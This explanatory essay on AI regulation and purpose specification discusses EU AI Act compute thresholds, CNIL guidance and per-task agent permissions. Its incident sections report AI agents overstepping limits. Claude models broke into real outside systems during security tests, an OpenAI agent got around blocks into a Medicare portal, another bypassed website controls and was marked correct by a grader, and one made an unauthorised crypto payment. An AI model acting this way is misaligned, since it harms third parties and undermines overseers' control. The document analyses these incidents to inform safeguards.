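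The second level is for models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced ones. Capability is hard to measure, so the Act presumes it for any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic calculations a computer performs. A common rule of thumb for estimating this number is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold. Doubling the parameters to 200 billion raises the total to about 1.2 × 10²⁵, which is above it.

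This test is attractive because nobody has to predict a model's use to apply it. But computation is only a rough guide to danger. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less training, so a new model below the threshold may be more capable than an older one above it. The Commission can partly address this by deciding to place a model below the threshold in the upper level.

Duties based on capability can't replace a review of purpose. Testing whether a model could help someone attack a power grid doesn't show whether the city's caseworkers have time to check its recommendations. In *General-purpose models and high-risk classification under the EU AI Act*, abeldantas, a member of the Commission's AI Act Advisory Forum, therefore wants regulators to apply the high-risk and systemic-risk rules in parallel, and warns that the systemic-risk rules rely on providers to report on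 themselves.

abeldantas also rejects the providers' objection to the Commission's draft guidelines, that they can't block every high-risk use, because they already train models to refuse requests for bomb-making instructions.

It is harder for a model to refuse to screen job applicants than to refuse to help build a bomb. A request for help with a bomb is usually recognisable from its content, but a request to assess a CV could come from a recruiter or from the person who wrote it. A model that refused both would be no help to jobseekers who want feedback on their CVs. It would be easier for the provider to keep applicant screening out of its own products, for example by not selling a tool that ranks applicants.

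### Stating a purpose for a general model

Well before ChatGPT, some critics of data protection law considered stated purposes obsolete. Biega and Finck quote two who thought innovation could flourish only if companies could process data without fixing a purpose in advance. Biega and Finck reply that data-driven systems could often work with much less data than companies collect. In a 2008 study they cite, each additional fact about a user improved personalised search results by less than the one before. Later studies found similar trends in translation, language modelling and image recognition.

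This reply works well for a search engine or a film recommender, which has a purpose even if nobody knows in advance which data will prove useful. It is a weaker defence of purpose specification for general-purpose models, because Biega and Finck examined systems for profiling, personalisation and decisions about people. A developer that could train its model on half as much text would still have to say what the model is for. Small improvements may also be worth a lot to a company that sells one model for thousands of tasks.

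France's data protection authority has a more direct answer. Under CNIL's *Define the purpose of the processing in the development phase*, a developer that already knows how people will use the finished system can rely on that use as the purpose of development too, if it is specified, explicit and legitimate. A developer that doesn't know must describe the type of system and what it could feasibly do. Here is how the developer of the model inside the benefits assistant might apply this:

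| What to state | Required by CNIL? | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Type of system | Yes | A large language model |
| Feasible functions and capabilities | Yes | Answers questions, summarises, translates and extracts facts from documents |
| Riskiest foreseeable capabilities | Recommended | Could write malicious code or infer someone's ethnic origin from a name |
| Functions excluded by design | Recommended | Does not identify people from photos |
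| Conditions of use | Recommended, as far as possible | A person checks any output that affects someone's rights |

A reviewer now has something definite to examine, even without a list of uses. If the model can infer ethnic origin, the city knows to check whether the assistant does so. If the developer later adds face recognition, anyone can see that the model exceeds its description.

The most useful items are optional, so a developer that met only the requirements could describe almost every chatbot in the same words and never mention a danger. CNIL also accepts a less precise purpose for scientific research datasets, because researchers may be unable to define their aims fully at the start. Developers discover some capabilities only after training, so they would need to test the finished model and correct the list.

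### What the deployer can know and what only the developer can test

Another reply is to leave purpose review to the deployer, since a general model acquires a purpose once someone puts it to work. A strong practical argument for this is that some problems appear only when a model is tested on data from the place where it will be used. Gstrein and colleagues cite a model that detected brain tumours well in scans from one medical centre but did significantly worse on similar scans from another. The purpose was the same at both centres, so even the most precise statement of it would not have revealed the problem, which could be found only by testing the model on the second centre's scans.

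The deployer can't do the whole review, however. Compare what the city and the model's developer can find out about the benefits assistant:

| Question | The city | The developer |
|---|---|---|
| Do caseworkers have time to check the recommendations? | Can find out | Can't see |
| Does the assistant wrongly flag one group of applicants more often? | Can test it on real applications | Can test the model only on other data |
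| What did the model learn from? | Knows only what the developer discloses | Can examine the training data |
| What can the model do without its safeguards? | Usually can't test | Can test before release |
| Does it misbehave in rare circumstances? | Sees only its own use | Can search records of many different tests |

The last difference can be very large. When Anthropic looked for cases of its models reaching the internet during tests, it searched roughly 481 million records of model activity, used Claude to review 9.2 million of them, and studied signals inside the models. A city doesn't have such records and can't study the internal signals of a commercial model in this way.

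It would be unfair to hold the city responsible for flaws it can't look for, or the model's developer for a shortage of caseworkers it can't see. The city buys its assistant from a software company, which buys the model from the developer, so a warning about the model has to pass through two contracts. The city should ask for the developer's own test results before it signs, because the software company may know little more about the model than the city does.

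### Why a purpose does not settle the means

An AI agent uses its tools over many steps and chooses each step based on the last. Someone can give an agent a precise and legitimate purpose and still not know how the agent will pursue it. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) describes dozens of breaches in which agents improvised ways to reach objectives that people had set.

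A reviewer can't check in advance every sequence of tools an agent might use. An agent that picks one of 10 tools at each of 20 steps has 10²⁰ possible sequences. Cutting the tools to three still leaves about 3.5 billion, but none of them sends an email if email is not one of the three. A reviewer can therefore check the tools far more easily than everything the agent might do with them.

Written instructions are less dependable over long tasks. Suppose an agent respects a written limit at 99.9% of its steps, and each step is independent:

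chance of at least one breach in 1,000 steps = 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

The steps in a real task are not independent, and an agent that has ignored one warning may be more likely to ignore the next. The example still shows why a limit that seems almost perfect in a short test can fail during a day's work.

### Claude models in outside systems

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic, the company behind Claude, disclosed that three of its models had entered the real systems of three outside organisations during security tests. According to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine in a fictional scenario and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The instructions stated that there was no internet access, but there was, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular,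 the company that built the exercises.

Anthropic later found a fourth case, from January. The four differ in ways that matter for purpose specification:

| Model | What it did |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, after identifying the company as real |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 real systems installed, and entered a security company's database |
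| An internal research model | Entered an unrelated company's system, then stopped when it concluded that the system was real |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Entered outside systems after it was unable to abort its task |

The tests had a legitimate purpose, since a developer needs to know before release whether its model could help attackers. A reviewer would have had good reason to approve that purpose. But none of the instructions specified which systems were part of the exercise or where Claude could look.

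In July, Anthropic thought a clear list of permitted and forbidden systems would probably have kept Claude off the internet. Its later experiments partly support this. When researchers reran parts of the Opus 4.7 case with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

Mythos 5 was harder to deter. When researchers edited the record of its run to make it clearer that the systems were real, its behavior changed little. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the exercise, it was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. Anthropic also built tests in which the only solution lay outside the stated scope, and Mythos 5 was again the model most willing to act against outsiders or leave its test environment.

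These results changed the company's explanation. In July it had described the cases as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. By September it had concluded that the models had also interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing, and had taken reckless steps to finish the task. The company was assessing its own products, but its second assessment is less flattering than its first, and METR, an independent evaluation organisation, has agreed to investigate.

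A purpose statement with a row for conditions would have included "no internet access", which was already in the instructions. That condition was false and gave the models a reason to treat real systems as part of a simulation, so an unchecked condition can be worse than none. Anthropic believes that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented all four cases, and someone could have tested the connection before each exercise began.

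Isolation is not always an option. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case in which the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took unauthorised actions online. Scientific American reports that in some of the institute's runs, agents exceeded their instructions even when they could have completed the task as intended. Although the institute had misconfigured some prompts and had no purpose-built system for monitoring the tests live, faulty isolation can't explain these cases.

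### The Medicare portal

The agent in an Australian case had a much more innocent task. Anthony Albanese explained in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026) that OpenAI's researchers used an internal model on 18 June to research public spending on medicine. The agent was repeatedly blocked, found a way around the blocks and entered non-public parts of a Medicare statistics portal.

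Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, adds that the agent had first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health body. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of a public model. It read parts of the portal's program files and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed personal information, and the government had found none by late September.

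The purpose statement "Research public spending on medicine" would pass almost any purpose review, but it does not specify whether the agent may use unpublished data or what it should do when a website refuses a request. A better statement would limit the agent to published figures and tell it to report any data it can't get. That might have helped, but the agent kept trying even after the portal had refused it several times.

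A list of approved websites might not have helped either, because a Medicare statistics portal is an obvious source for this research and would probably have been on the list. Giving the agent saved copies of published pages would have been safer, since it couldn't have changed anything on the government's server. The researchers would have had to collect the pages first, and the agent might have missed newer figures, but these are minor drawbacks for an internal research task.

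After a series of such cases, OpenAI has since gone further by blocking its models from the live internet during training and evaluation and extending its monitoring, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). Blocking internet access would not work for a product that customers buy to search the web. Such a product needs limits on which sites it can visit and on what it can do at each one.

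The monitoring was very slow. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach internally by 12 August, nearly two months after it happened, and emailed the Australian agency on 10 September. The agency noticed the email the next day, and the Prime Minister's office learned of the breach more than a week later. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) quotes a security researcher who advises organisations to assume they can't see what their agents do unless they monitor them in real time.

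The Australian agency was not OpenAI's customer, had no contract with OpenAI that could restrict the agent, and had never seen a statement of the agent's purpose. The "people affected" row for an agent with internet access should therefore include the owners and users of every system the agent can reach. That row would be impractically long, which is a good reason to reduce the agent's reach.

Training can make the problem worse by rewarding results regardless of the means. In another of the 19 cases OpenAI had published by mid-October, an agent bypassed the controls on an unnamed government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. The automated grader did not consistently flag the bypass and marked some of the responses correct. In a third case, a model made an unauthorised payment from a cryptocurrency wallet it had found online. Forlini reports that the model's written reasoning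 raised the question of permission, then described the money as "effectively abandoned".

### Permissions for one task at a time

A developer can write a separate scope for each task and enforce it with software that the agent can't change. For the research on medicine spending, the scope might look like this:

| Part of the task | Written limit | Control outside the model |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Published spending figures | The agent can open only saved copies |
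| Actions | Read, calculate and write a report | It has no tools for payments or uploads |
| Blocked requests | Report the missing data | The software pauses after a refusal |
| Duration | Two hours | Access expires automatically |
| New sources | A researcher must approve them | The agent can't approve its own requests |

Each control works even if the instructions contain a mistake. If the researcher forgets to forbid payments, for example, the agent still has no way to make one.

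The permissions for a task should also be narrower than those of the person who assigns it. One way to ensure this is to allow only actions that appear in three sets:

allowed actions = what the user may do ∩ what the agent may do ∩ what the task needs

The symbol ∩ means "in both". Suppose a caseworker may read and change files, her agent may read files and send emails, and the task is to summarise one application. Reading is the only action in all three sets, and the task needs only one file, so the agent may read that file and do nothing else.

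Most agents have a fixed set of permissions, which makes it difficult to limit them to what the current request needs. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) proposes short-lived certificates that limit an agent's tools according to that request. These work best for narrow requests. "Summarise this application" clearly needs one file, while "sort out the backlog" could justify access to everything. If a language model decides what a request needs, it can misread the request, or a hidden instruction might influence it.

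The city could instead have a person approve each permission. That is reasonable for payments and deletions, but a caseworker who has to approve 50 requests a day will soon approve them without reading them. It makes more sense to let the agent read a small set of files freely and ask her only about actions that are hard to undo.

Written rules are still worth having. In the hiring experiment by Roy and colleagues, a written rule stopped most, but not all, unauthorised changes. Even a few failures are too many if a request could empty a bank account, so the city should also use permissions to limit the damage when the agent misbehaves.

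Monitors can add protection where a task needs broad permissions. Anthropic tested several on records of its three main incidents. Its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour, and the filters in one of its coding products would have blocked two of the three incidents. A monitor that read the models' reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the reasoning led it to classify the systems as simulated. A monitor should therefore check what an agent does and whose systems it affects, without relying on the agent's explanation.

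Nobody knows how often agents exceed their tasks in ordinary use. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 cases from public sources, 21 from Anthropic's reports on its models and three from an OpenAI post. The split probably depends more on which companies publish such cases than on whose agents exceed their tasks. To compare suppliers, a city would need them all to report in the same way, including the agent's task, its permissions and a log of its actions.

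Narrow permissions also make agents less useful, because much of their value comes from finding solutions that nobody planned. A researcher may want an agent to find an unexpected source, which it can't do if it is limited to a saved collection of pages. The city can allow an agent more freedom when it only reads public information and much less when it can spend money or change records. The city must still review the agent's purpose, since an agent with access to only the caseworkers' log could use it to rank caseworkers by speed.
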